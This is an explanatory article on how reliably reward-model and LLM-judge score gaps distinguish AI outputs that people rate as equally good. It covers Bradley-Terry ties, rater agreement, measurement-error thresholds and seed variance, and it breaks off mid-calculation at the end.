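# Reward model and LLM judge scores on outputs that people find equally good

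## What would it mean for a score to tell two outputs apart?

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and a response and return a number that estimates how good the response is. An LLM judge does a similar job without special training. It is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, prompted to grade a response or choose between two. Developers use both because human ratings are slow and expensive. They use the scores to rank AI systems, choose which of several draft answers a user sees, and guide the training of new models. All of these uses depend on differences between scores. If one response gets 7.2 and another gets 6.9, the first is treated as better. Whether a gap of 0.3 means anything depends on how much the scorer errs, and on whether the two responses differ in quality at all.

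### Where the numbers come from

Engineers usually build a reward model out of a language model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a "head" that outputs a single number. The training data are comparisons: raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links those picks to scores:

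P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 52.5% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' picks as probable as possible.

Only the difference r(A) − r(B) appears in the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no probability. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where x is the prompt, y the response and C(x) any constant that depends only on the prompt. The reward models r and r′ fit the data equally well. So a 4 for a poem and a 2 for a piece of tax advice do not show that the poem is better as a poem than the advice is as advice. (Reward models that learn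 from ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, do not have this problem.) Score gaps also can't be compared directly between reward models. In an example from *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model's scores for answers to a single question go as low as −21.9, while another's all lie between 0.031 and 0.084.

The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't allow for ties. If raters must choose between two equally good responses and do so at random, the votes split evenly, and a perfectly fitted reward model would give both responses the same score. Real models almost never do, because the score is a weighted sum of features (4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA 7B), and two different texts almost never produce exactly the same sum. The scores therefore almost always put the responses to a prompt in a strict order, even when people find some of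 them equally good.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, reproduce an example scored by ten reward models that other researchers had trained on the same data. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The average gap between the two scores is 0.0027, which is nearly a tie. But the standard deviation across the models is 0.22, so a typical model scores one reply about 0.2 higher than the other, and which reply scores higher depends on the model. A 1967 extension of the formula allows ties through a parameter θ. At θ = 2, two responses with equal scores tie a third of the time, but conventional preference data contain no ties from which to estimate θ.

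### Scoring alone and scoring side by side

A reward model of this kind scores responses pointwise, meaning one at a time, and the gap between two responses is the difference between their scores. An LLM judge can work pointwise or pairwise. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines a pairwise judge as one that takes an instruction and two responses and chooses one of the responses.

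How often a judge ties two outputs depends heavily on whether it scores each one separately (pointwise) or compares them directly (pairwise). In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and tied 66.5% of the pairs, against 16.1% in the reference labels. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the same model which response was better and allowed it to answer "tie". Ties fell from 59.8% under pointwise scoring to 3.9%. Where the pointwise scores had tied but the reference labels had not, the pairwise verdict was right 78.5% of the time. Much of the pointwise tying therefore came from the coarse scale. *PersEvalBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 403 matched pairs, in which one response uses what is known about the user properly and the other misuses it.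 Pointwise scoring tied 35.9% of these pairs, and pairwise comparison picked the right response 89.0% of the time.

These tests mostly reward finding a difference where one exists, so they don't show that pairwise judging has solved the problem. A judge that calls a tie 3.9% of the time will also pick a winner in most pairs of equally good outputs, and measuring how often it picks correctly on unequal pairs doesn't reveal this.

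### What people do with the scores

The most public use of comparisons between outputs is to rank systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, works pairwise, as do the automated benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A ranking combines verdicts on many prompts, so a wrong verdict on one of them has a limited effect.

In best-of-n selection, a language model produces n responses to one prompt, a scorer grades them, and the user gets the response with the highest score. A lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10, and only the ordering within the prompt matters. In Landesberg's main benchmark, which had 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each, the judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall. Within prompts the correlation was 0.27, because 74% of the variation in the judge's scores was between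 prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Selection by the judge achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random selection that perfect selection would have achieved.

The third use is training. Here an algorithm changes the model itself (the "policy") so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. The usual objective, to make as large as possible, is

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

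KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical. The KL penalty discourages that movement, and λ sets how strongly. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt still has no effect on training, since it adds the same amount whichever response the model gives. The size of the gap between two scores now matters, because training weighs it against the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty can limit the damage from a faulty reward model but does not correct its faults.

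### Four ways for people to find two responses equivalent

Suppose four raters compare two responses and split two to two. At least four different situations could produce that split, and the right score gap depends on which one did.

The responses may have *equal value*. Several players won a title at Wimbledon in 2019, so any of their names is an equally good answer to a request for one winner. Viswanathan and colleagues build their theory on this case. They treat true quality as a whole number, which divides the responses to a prompt into a finite set of classes, each containing equally good responses. They can then ask separately whether a scorer ranks unequal responses correctly and whether it gives equal ones the same score.

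Or there may be a *sub-threshold difference*, one that exists but is too small for a single rater to detect. Viswanathan and colleagues defend their classes partly by appeal to this limit on human perception, but that argument is weaker than it looks. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) presents a theory of preference in which indifference need not carry over from one pair to the next. In Luce's example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker cannot tell any cup from its neighbor, yet prefers the first to the last. No sorting of the cups into classes can fit both facts. If raters' ties are like this, a scorer that gave every indistinguishable pair an exact tie would have to give all 401 cups the same score. Small score gaps can therefore be correct,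 and enough votes would show it, but that may take many votes: if raters pick the better response 52% of the time, it takes about 2,400 independent votes to distinguish that from a coin toss at the 95% level.

*Split opinion* can produce the same vote totals as a tie, even though the individual raters have clear preferences. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one system wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Some raters want the long answer, some want the short one, and perhaps none of them thinks the two are equally good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took this example from one of the two preference datasets they examined in *Diverging Preferences*, and found that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to more than one reading. Treating such votes as noise around a single true answer misdescribes them. A reward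 model that outputs one number per response cannot record that half the people strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

Last, there may be an *unseen difference*, where one response is better, possibly much better, but the raters lack the knowledge or time to notice. Zhang and colleagues observe that errors in responses can be hard to detect. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group of integers, and a response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know number theory could easily miss the error.

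| Kind of equivalence | Score gap an ideal scorer would give | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Zero | More votes and better-informed votes both stay level |
| Sub-threshold difference | Small, in the right direction | A slight lean across very many votes |
| Split opinion | Depends on whose preferences the score should follow | The same raters choose the same side when asked again |
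| Unseen difference | Possibly large | Experts, or a way to check the answer, favor one side |

### Error that averages out and error that does not

Measurement error is variation in a score that comes from the scorer or the procedure, not the quality of the response. Bland (1996), in *Statistics Notes*, gives the example of a schoolchild whose lung function reads 190, 220, 200 and 200 liters per minute on four attempts. The standard deviation of such repeated readings, which is their typical distance from their average, gives the size of the random error. Averaging more readings reduces the random error in the result.

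Systematic error, by contrast, stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement, according to the JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement. If a judge gives every response with bullet points an extra half point, every repeat will include the extra half point. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows how this limits a benchmark. Adding judges reduces the effect of one judge's leaning toward a particular system, but adding test questions does not. With one judge scoring pointwise against a rubric, the share of score variation that reflected real differences between systems therefore had a ceiling, which was between 0.600 and 0.798 in the designs tested. Pairwise judging, with each pair shown in both orders, raised the ceiling to 0.986.

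A reward model that runs without any randomness gives the same response the same score every time, so its error on repetition is zero. By that standard, every gap between its scores exceeds its measurement error, however small the gap. But consistency alone doesn't make those gaps meaningful. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless.

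Varying a reward model's training exposes error that repeated scoring misses, because rescoring a response with the same model changes nothing that could cause the error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, which differed only in the random seeds of their two training stages. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data. Yet when two models from different first-stage seeds each chose the best of 16 responses on the summarization and dialogue tasks, they disagreed more than half the time. Each of these models gives the same response the same score every time. Viswanathan and colleagues also stress that a reward model's error, though it looks random across responses, is a fixed function of the response, which a policy in training can learn.

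### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that is not measurement error. It equals T / (T + E), where T is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the stable differences between responses and E is the variance of the error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a value of 0.7 as 70% true quality differences and 30% error, but the 70% also includes the effects of stable biases, such as a judge's preference for bullet points. In test theory, a true score is the average over infinitely many repeats, so it concerns consistency, not accuracy, as Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues (2016) explain in a guide to the COSMIN standards for health measurement.

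The ratio also depends on which responses are scored. Suppose a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the responses' true scores have a standard deviation of 3, its reliability is 9/10. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same scorer's reliability is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found this effect in KR-20, a common reliability statistic that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank responses. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulation, with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only the mix of responses moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. Responses that people find equally good have similar true scores almost by definition, so a reliability figure from a varied test set will overstate how reliably a scorer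 can choose among them.

Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure, and a score can be reliable without being valid. Chen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They made some edits that should not affect the verdict, such as changes of register, and others that should change it, such as removing a hedge. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the first kind of edit but changed it on only 31.9% of the second.

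### The smallest gap that exceeds random error

Suppose two responses each receive one score, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. When one score is subtracted from the other, the variances of the errors add, so the gap has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the errors are normally distributed and the responses are equally good, 95% of gaps will fall within 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, of zero. Bland derives this limit in a short note, *What is the origin of the formula for repeatablity?*, and clinical researchers call it the smallest detectable change.

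Scores of 8 and 6 fall short of the 2.77 threshold. Equally good responses would show a gap of 2 or more about 16% of the time. The 8 may still be the better choice if someone has to pick, but the scores don't establish a difference. A gap of 2.77 is wide in Bradley-Terry terms, where it gives the higher-scoring response a 94% chance of being preferred. Averaging four independent scores per response halves the threshold to 1.39. The threshold also falls if the two errors tend to rise and fall together because the scorer rates every response to that prompt too high, since part of the error then cancels in the subtraction.

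The 95% applies to one pair chosen in advance, but best-of-n selection compares many responses. Among 16 equally good responses scored with this amount of error, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 3.5 on average, well above 2.77.

Passing the threshold rules out only random error. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults*, a paper on brain stimulation, warns alongside the formula that a "real" change in a reading need not reflect a change in the thing of interest, or matter to the patient. For example, a scorer that adds six points for a bulleted list would pass the threshold almost every time.

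## How finely can people tell outputs apart?

Two outputs' scores can differ by more than the scorer's random error even when a reader would notice no difference between the outputs. Researchers check this by comparing scores with human judgments, which also contain measurement error. Raters often disagree with one another and sometimes reverse their own choices within days. Researchers can detect very slight preferences by combining many votes, but not reliably from a single vote.

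### How often raters agree

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic found that crowdworkers agreed on the better of two responses only about 60% to 70% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. People still quote this 60% to 70% range, which comes from early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the use of reward models in training.

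Agreement varies more widely in recent studies. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three PhD students judge the same 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts, with a tie option. Any two students gave the same answer on 77% to 80% of the pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, barely more often than if they had flipped coins.

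A tie option lowers the agreement expected by chance, so raw agreement percentages from different designs are hard to compare. Many researchers therefore report kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations and reached a kappa of 0.52, about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

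Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that raters were careless. *IsoVRBench* (2026) made pairs of video clips that differed by one deliberate intervention, and raters compared 45 pairs for each of eight interventions, again with ties allowed. Their answers matched the intended label 98% to 100% of the time for six of the interventions, 93% for Frame Hold and 84% for Reduced Steps. People do this task well when the difference is clear, and they match the label less often as the difference gets harder to see.

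Agreement on ratings of single responses varies even more between studies. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated AI responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. Among the 16 experts in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), it was 0.158. Part of this gap may be due to differences in how widely the responses varied in quality.

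Averaging helps a great deal in both cases. If two raters correlate at r on average, the mean of k raters has a reliability of about

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For the nine annotators it gives 0.996, matching the panel reliability the study reports. For the 16 experts it gives 0.75. So a panel can be fairly reliable even when any two of its members hardly agree, and a scorer that tracks the panel average may look much better when compared with that average than with a single person.

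### How often people choose a tie

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a language model wrote one response with access to notes about the person and the other without them. People answered on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, 148 (18%) were ties.

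That figure probably understates how often people would call ordinary pairs equal, because the researchers picked, for each participant, the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the notes made the most difference. The rate also depended on which model wrote the responses. Under the standard instructions for using the notes, participants called 21.1% of the pairs from GPT-5.2 equal, but 9.8% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

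Ties are much more common in translation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examines a dataset in which expert translators marked the errors in each translation. Two translations of the same sentence tie if their error scores are equal, which happened in 53% of English–German pairs, 44% of English–Russian pairs and 42% of Chinese–English pairs. Most of the tied pairs contained no errors at all. As translation systems improve, more of their outputs will have no errors, so the share of ties should rise.

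But these translators scored each translation on its own and never chose "tie". Some ties arise only because counting whole errors is a coarse measure, just as the 0-to-100 scale produced some ties for the LLM judge in Landesberg's tests. An error count also doesn't record any preference between two correct translations. So the 18% and the 53% don't measure the same thing, and there is no general human tie rate to compare a scorer against. A fair comparison would use the same pairs and the same question for people and the scorer.

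### Asking the same person twice

People disagree partly because of error and partly because their tastes differ. Asking the same person the same question again removes most of the effect of taste, but few studies of AI outputs report the result. In the memory study, ten participants came back after three days and judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had first answered "slightly better".

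The sample is very small. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 41% to 75% for the "slightly better" rate and from about 60% to 84% for the "much better" rate. These intervals overlap so much that chance could account for the difference between the rates, and they should be wider because each person contributed several comparisons. However, a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so someone answering at random would have kept to the same side less than half the time. The slight preferences may therefore be somewhat more stable than 58.6% suggests.

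Based on these numbers, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 clear preferences. That is sensible for a clean test, but the model's 72.8% accuracy was measured on the pairs people find easiest to judge, so it doesn't show how well the model judges close ones.

That accuracy can exceed 73.9%, even though people repeat their own choices only that often. Suppose a person prefers one response in every pair and picks it with probability p each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)², which is about 74% when p is 85%. A model that always predicted the preferred response would then match 85% of single votes. Its accuracy is higher because it is compared with one vote that contains random error, while repeating a choice involves two such votes.

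Companies could collect such data cheaply. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose slipping duplicates into an annotator's normal work. In their model the annotator attends to a share η of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. Even when attentive, the annotator guesses with probability δ. The two answers then match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If there are no ties, a 68% match rate would mean that η(1 − δ) is 0.36. The annotator might be attentive about a third of the time and perfectly consistent then, or always attentive but unsure about most pairs. We can't tell which is true from the match rate alone. The difference matters for measuring how finely people can tell outputs apart, because the inconsistency reflects the limits of human judgment only in the second case.

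### Noise, weak preferences and split opinion

Agreement between different people is ambiguous in the same way. If two raters agree on 65% of the pairs in a dataset, every pair might split opinion 77 to 23, because 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. Or the raters might always agree on 30% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 70%, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 is also 0.65.

A good scorer would give every pair in the first dataset a score gap of about 1.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but would give 70% of the pairs in the second dataset no gap. The best possible accuracy against single votes is 77% in the first dataset and 65% in the second.

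Adding a third rater doesn't help distinguish the two datasets. With two options, the pairwise agreement rate determines how often three raters are unanimous, which is on 47.5% of pairs in both datasets. The common design of three raters per pair therefore cannot show whether a dataset consists of mild preferences or of clear ones mixed with ties. Ten raters per pair would show this, because all ten would agree on about 8% of the pairs in the first dataset and 30% in the second.

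Even ten votes leave open why people split. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what they call indeterminate rating tasks, in which more than one answer can be correct. They separate three things that shape a vote. Raters may understand the question differently, they may slip, and they may find several answers reasonable but have to choose one. In symbols,

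O = F · E · θ

where θ holds the shares of raters with each considered position, E the probabilities of slips, F the probabilities of picking each permitted answer, and O the resulting votes.

For example, suppose 40% of raters think A is better, 20% think B is better and 40% could defend either choice. If the undecided raters split evenly, the vote is 60 to 40. If they all choose the response they saw first, and that was A, the vote is 80 to 20, even though nobody's opinion of the responses has changed. A vote of 60 to 40 could also come from a group in which every rater is certain.

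Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal θ, even if raters never slip, unless each possible position has its own answer. They suggest adding options such as "maybe", or letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with a full set of options was as useful for selecting an LLM judge as three ratings per item without one. Forced choices mattered more there than slips did, because both people and judges had to pick a single answer, while slips affected only the human ratings.

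They also show what can go wrong with real labels, using comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". If 30% of the raters who picked it would also have accepted "toxic", the judge that best matches the majority vote is Claude Sonnet 3.5. But its decisions to allow or suppress a comment would then agree with the raters' 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The 30% is an assumption that cannot be checked against the original labels.

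Some disagreement can be traced to what people value, such as the disputes over length in Zhang and colleagues' data. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people which response was better and, separately, how the responses compared on particular attributes, such as which was more specific. Seven people judged 23 cases. Two of them agreed on the better response 62.1% of the time but on the attributes 92.3% of the time, so they saw much the same differences but weighed them differently.

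Twenty-three cases are few, and the researchers chose 21 of them because LLM judges disagreed about them.

 

The pattern does fit a much larger set of comparisons by the LLM judges. In one comparison, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

Labels of this kind are easily mistaken for errors. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on common preference datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, and 48% in SHP, but under 4% in HelpSteer. Such a program relies on a model's predictions and doesn't check with the raters again, so it can flag sincere minority opinions as well as mistakes.

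### How many votes a slight preference takes

Suppose that 55% of the relevant population would choose A over B. A study needs about 780 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. The number rises steeply as the split approaches even:

| True split | Matching Bradley-Terry score gap | How often two raters agree | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 0.08 | 50.1% | 4,900 |
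| 55–45 | 0.20 | 50.5% | 780 |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 52% | 190 |
| 75–25 | 1.10 | 62.5% | 29 |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | 82% | 10 |

(The 2,400 votes given earlier for a 52% preference make a result of exactly 52 to 48 significant, but a study of that size would miss the preference about half the time.)

The second row applies to the two replies about a running routine. Their scores typically differ by about 0.2, which predicts a 55–45 preference for the higher-scored reply. Three raters are too few to confirm or refute that prediction, and two raters would agree on such a pair barely more often than on a true tie.

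Even unusually large panels are too small to detect slight preferences reliably. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgments for each pair of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. With 25 votes, a majority must be at least 18 to 7 to differ significantly from an even split. If people truly preferred one response 55–45, it would win by that margin or more only about 6% of the time. The panels are far more useful for showing where opinion is divided, and the study found that the amount of disagreement varied widely from pair to pair.

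Pooling votes across pairs lets researchers study small score gaps with fewer votes than testing each pair separately. Instead of collecting 780 votes on one pair, a researcher can collect one vote on each of 780 pairs with score gaps of about the same size, and count how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. This shows how well a gap of that size predicts people's preferences on average, but not which response people prefer in any individual pair.

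### How large a metric difference has to be

Machine translation researchers have done something close to this for whole systems. They have long compared systems using automatic metrics, whose scales differ so much that a one-point gain can be large on one metric and trivial on another. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) set out to express such gains in terms of human judgment.

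They started from 6,530 pairs of systems that people had evaluated. For each pair they computed the difference between the systems' average metric scores. Then, for any given difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often the metric and the human evaluation favored the same system. A smooth curve through these results,

f(x) = a / (1 + e^(−bx))

converts a metric difference x into an expected rate of agreement. The value a is the most that the metric can reach however large the difference becomes, and b sets how fast it gets there.

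| Agreement with the human ranking | BLEU difference | CometKiwi difference |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | Never reached | 0.85 |

BLEU, the older metric, counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. CometKiwi is a trained model that needs no reference. When one system scores one BLEU point higher than another, there is about a one-in-three chance that people would rank them the other way.

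Kocmi and colleagues prefer this measure to a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the two systems were equal. A p-value depends on the size of the test set. When they scored the same systems on more and more sentences, the average difference stayed about the same while the p-value kept falling. With enough sentences, a difference too small for people to notice becomes statistically significant. They still recommend significance tests alongside the agreement rate, particularly for small differences, which could plausibly be due to chance.

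These thresholds are averages and can mislead in a particular case. A difference of two BLEU points agreed with people about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Almost none of the systems used LLMs. The thresholds also apply to averages over whole test sets, where much of the error on single sentences cancels out, so a CometKiwi difference of 0.85 between two individual translations is far less reliable. Agreement with a human ranking also doesn't show that a person would notice the difference, because the ranking combines many ratings and can favor a system whose advantage no individual rater would have spotted.

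### Choosing a threshold for ties

Deutsch and colleagues work with single translations. They found that trained metrics almost never give two translations the same score. COMET-22 and Metric-X, two of the best, tied at most 1.3% of pairs, while the human scores tied around half. When humans score two translations equally, a metric that scores them differently is wrong, however small the difference. To fix this, tie calibration treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. It searches for the ε that gives the highest accuracy, which is the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly calls a tie.

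A scorer might give 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 to three responses that people find equally good, and 5.0 to a fourth that they find better. With no tie threshold, it gets only the three pairs that include the better response right, out of six. At ε = 0.3, the other three pairs become ties and all six are right. At ε = 1.0, every pair is a tie, so only the three pairs of equally good responses are right.

On the English–German data, Metric-X reached 60.5% accuracy at its best threshold of 0.04, and COMET-22 reached 59.4% at 0.11. A dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%. Calibration makes the evaluation fairer, but the metrics still don't distinguish finely between translations. COMET-22 was better at recognizing ties than at ordering the remaining pairs, probably because so many of the ties were between flawless translations with high scores.

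The threshold doesn't always work on new data. For the metric BLEURT-20, moving it between the 2021 and 2022 English–German sets changed accuracy by only about 2%. It transferred badly for Chinese–English, which Deutsch and colleagues suspect was because people had tied 23% of the pairs in one year and 41% in the other. A tuned threshold depends on how many ties the data contain as well as how precise the metric is, so it can't serve as a fixed limit of human perception. The ties it produces are also not transitive, as with Luce's coffee cups. At a threshold of 1, scores of 1 and 3 both tie with 2 but not with each other.

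### What exists for reward models

The closest studies of reward models and LLM judges each lack part of what Kocmi and colleagues provide. Wang and colleagues, whose ten reward models produced the running-routine example, sorted pairs from HH-RLHF by how much higher, on average, the models scored the response that the human rater had chosen than the one the rater had rejected. They then asked GPT-4 to relabel the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 54.4% of the time in the group with gaps nearest zero, 95.6% where the reward models most strongly favored the chosen response, and only 16.4% where they most strongly favored the rejected one. Larger gaps were clearly more informative, but the new labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, and a judge and a reward model may share preferences that people don't have.

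*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) covers speech quality and sorts pairs by the gap between human ratings, not between model scores. 

All the reward models it tested made most of their mistakes on the pairs that people had rated closest together. Even the best model got at least 40% of those pairs wrong. Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the human averages, which are uncertain when two recordings are nearly equal.

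The persuasion study sorts pairs by the gap between a judge's scores and uses human votes. Two people agreed on 58.4% of the pairs with small gaps, 51.5% of those with medium gaps and 58.3% of those with large gaps. The judge matched the human majority on 70.6%, 70.6% and 75.0% of them, respectively. On this task, a larger score gap hardly indicated that people would find the choice easier.

None of these studies reports the score gap at which people start to agree with a current reward model. Measuring agreement at different gaps would require grouping pairs of outputs by score gap, letting raters answer "tie", and collecting around 780 votes in any group where the expected preference is 55 to 45. The votes could then be compared with the preference rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for each group.

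## How much do reward model scores change when quality does not?

Comparing score gaps with human votes is expensive. A cheaper test, which needs no raters, is to change something that has no bearing on which response is better and measure the resulting change in the score gap, all of which is measurement error.

A reward model that runs without randomness gives the same text the same score every time, so the test has to vary something else, such as the model's training or the wording of the input. In training, the pretraining seed sets the starting values of the underlying language model and the sample of text it first learns from. The training seed sets the starting values of the scoring head and the order of the data when the model later learns from human comparisons. The preference data are also a sample, and a second batch of comparisons from the same raters would have led to somewhat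 different scores. The wording of the input can vary because a user could have typed the same question differently, and a response could have made the same points in other words.

A developer usually works with one seed, one sample and one wording, each chosen more or less arbitrarily. If a different seed would have reversed the score gap between two responses, that gap is weak evidence that one is better.

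### Ten scores for one answer

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, scored the same responses using ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. When one prompt asked who created Superman, the models gave widely different scores to a response that correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster.

They then repeated this across RewardBench, a standard benchmark that gives each prompt an accepted (better) response and a rejected (worse) one. Scores ran from 1 to 20. On the Chat prompts, the variance of the accepted response's score across the ten models averaged 4.22, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points.

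Much of this variation is harmless. If one model scores every response to a prompt 4 points higher than another model does, the gaps between the responses' scores are the same for both models. The error therefore has to be estimated on those gaps.

On Chat, the variance of the gap averaged 2.37. If the errors in the two scores had been unrelated, it would have been about twice the single-score variance, or 8.4. Multiplying the single-score standard deviation by √2 and 1.96, as in Bland's formula, would therefore give a threshold of 5.7 points, when the correct figure is 1.96 × √2.37, or about 3.0. The same calculation for the other parts of the benchmark gives:

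| RewardBench prompts | Mean variance of one score | Mean variance of the gap | Rough 95% threshold for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.0 points |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 1.8 points |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 2.4 points |
| Reasoning (math and code) | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.6 points |

Three points is a large difference, since a 75–25 preference, which is clear enough for most purposes, corresponds to a gap of only 1.1 points. The error on an average Chat prompt would hide a gap that small.

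The averages hide large differences between prompts. Half of the Chat prompts had a gap variance below 1.38, which puts their thresholds below 2.3 points, while others had variances far above the average. A single threshold for all of Chat would therefore reject some reliable gaps and accept some unreliable ones.

The low figure for Reasoning is hard to interpret because some of its pairs are a correct and a faulty version of the same short program. A reward model will tend to give such similar texts similar scores, which shrinks both the error and the gap between the two scores. A threshold of 0.6 is low enough to be useful only if the gaps are usually wider than 0.6, and we can't tell that from the variances alone.

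The ten models were also more alike than "independently trained" suggests. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. They then froze everything except the final layer and trained ten scoring heads on top of it, each with 2,048 weights. The heads shared one internal representation of the text, so the variances leave out any error that arises in the layers below, which could make the thresholds too low. The thresholds could also be too high, because the heads trained for only half a pass through the data and some of their disagreement may be left over from random starting values that longer training would have erased.

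### Twenty-five models with the same accuracy

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then trained each of these models five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

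How often two of these models picked the same response as the best of several depended on which seeds they shared. The ranges below cover summarization and dialogue at all three sizes:

| Candidates per prompt | Same pick, different pretraining seeds | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78–81% | 86–90% | 50% |
| 16 | 39–45% | 55–70% | 6% |

The pretraining seed matters more than the training seed, but most developers never vary it because each new seed requires pretraining a language model again. Larger models did not agree more than smaller ones.

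The row for two candidates is the most useful because it shows how often the seed changes which response scores higher. With different pretraining seeds, the order changed for about one pair in five. Each pair consisted of two responses from the same language model to the same prompt, as in best-of-n selection.

A rough calculation converts this into the share of gaps that exceed the error. Suppose each model's gap is the sum of a part that all seeds share and an independent part that belongs to the seed, both normally distributed. Two models then order a pair differently with probability

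arccos(ρ) / π

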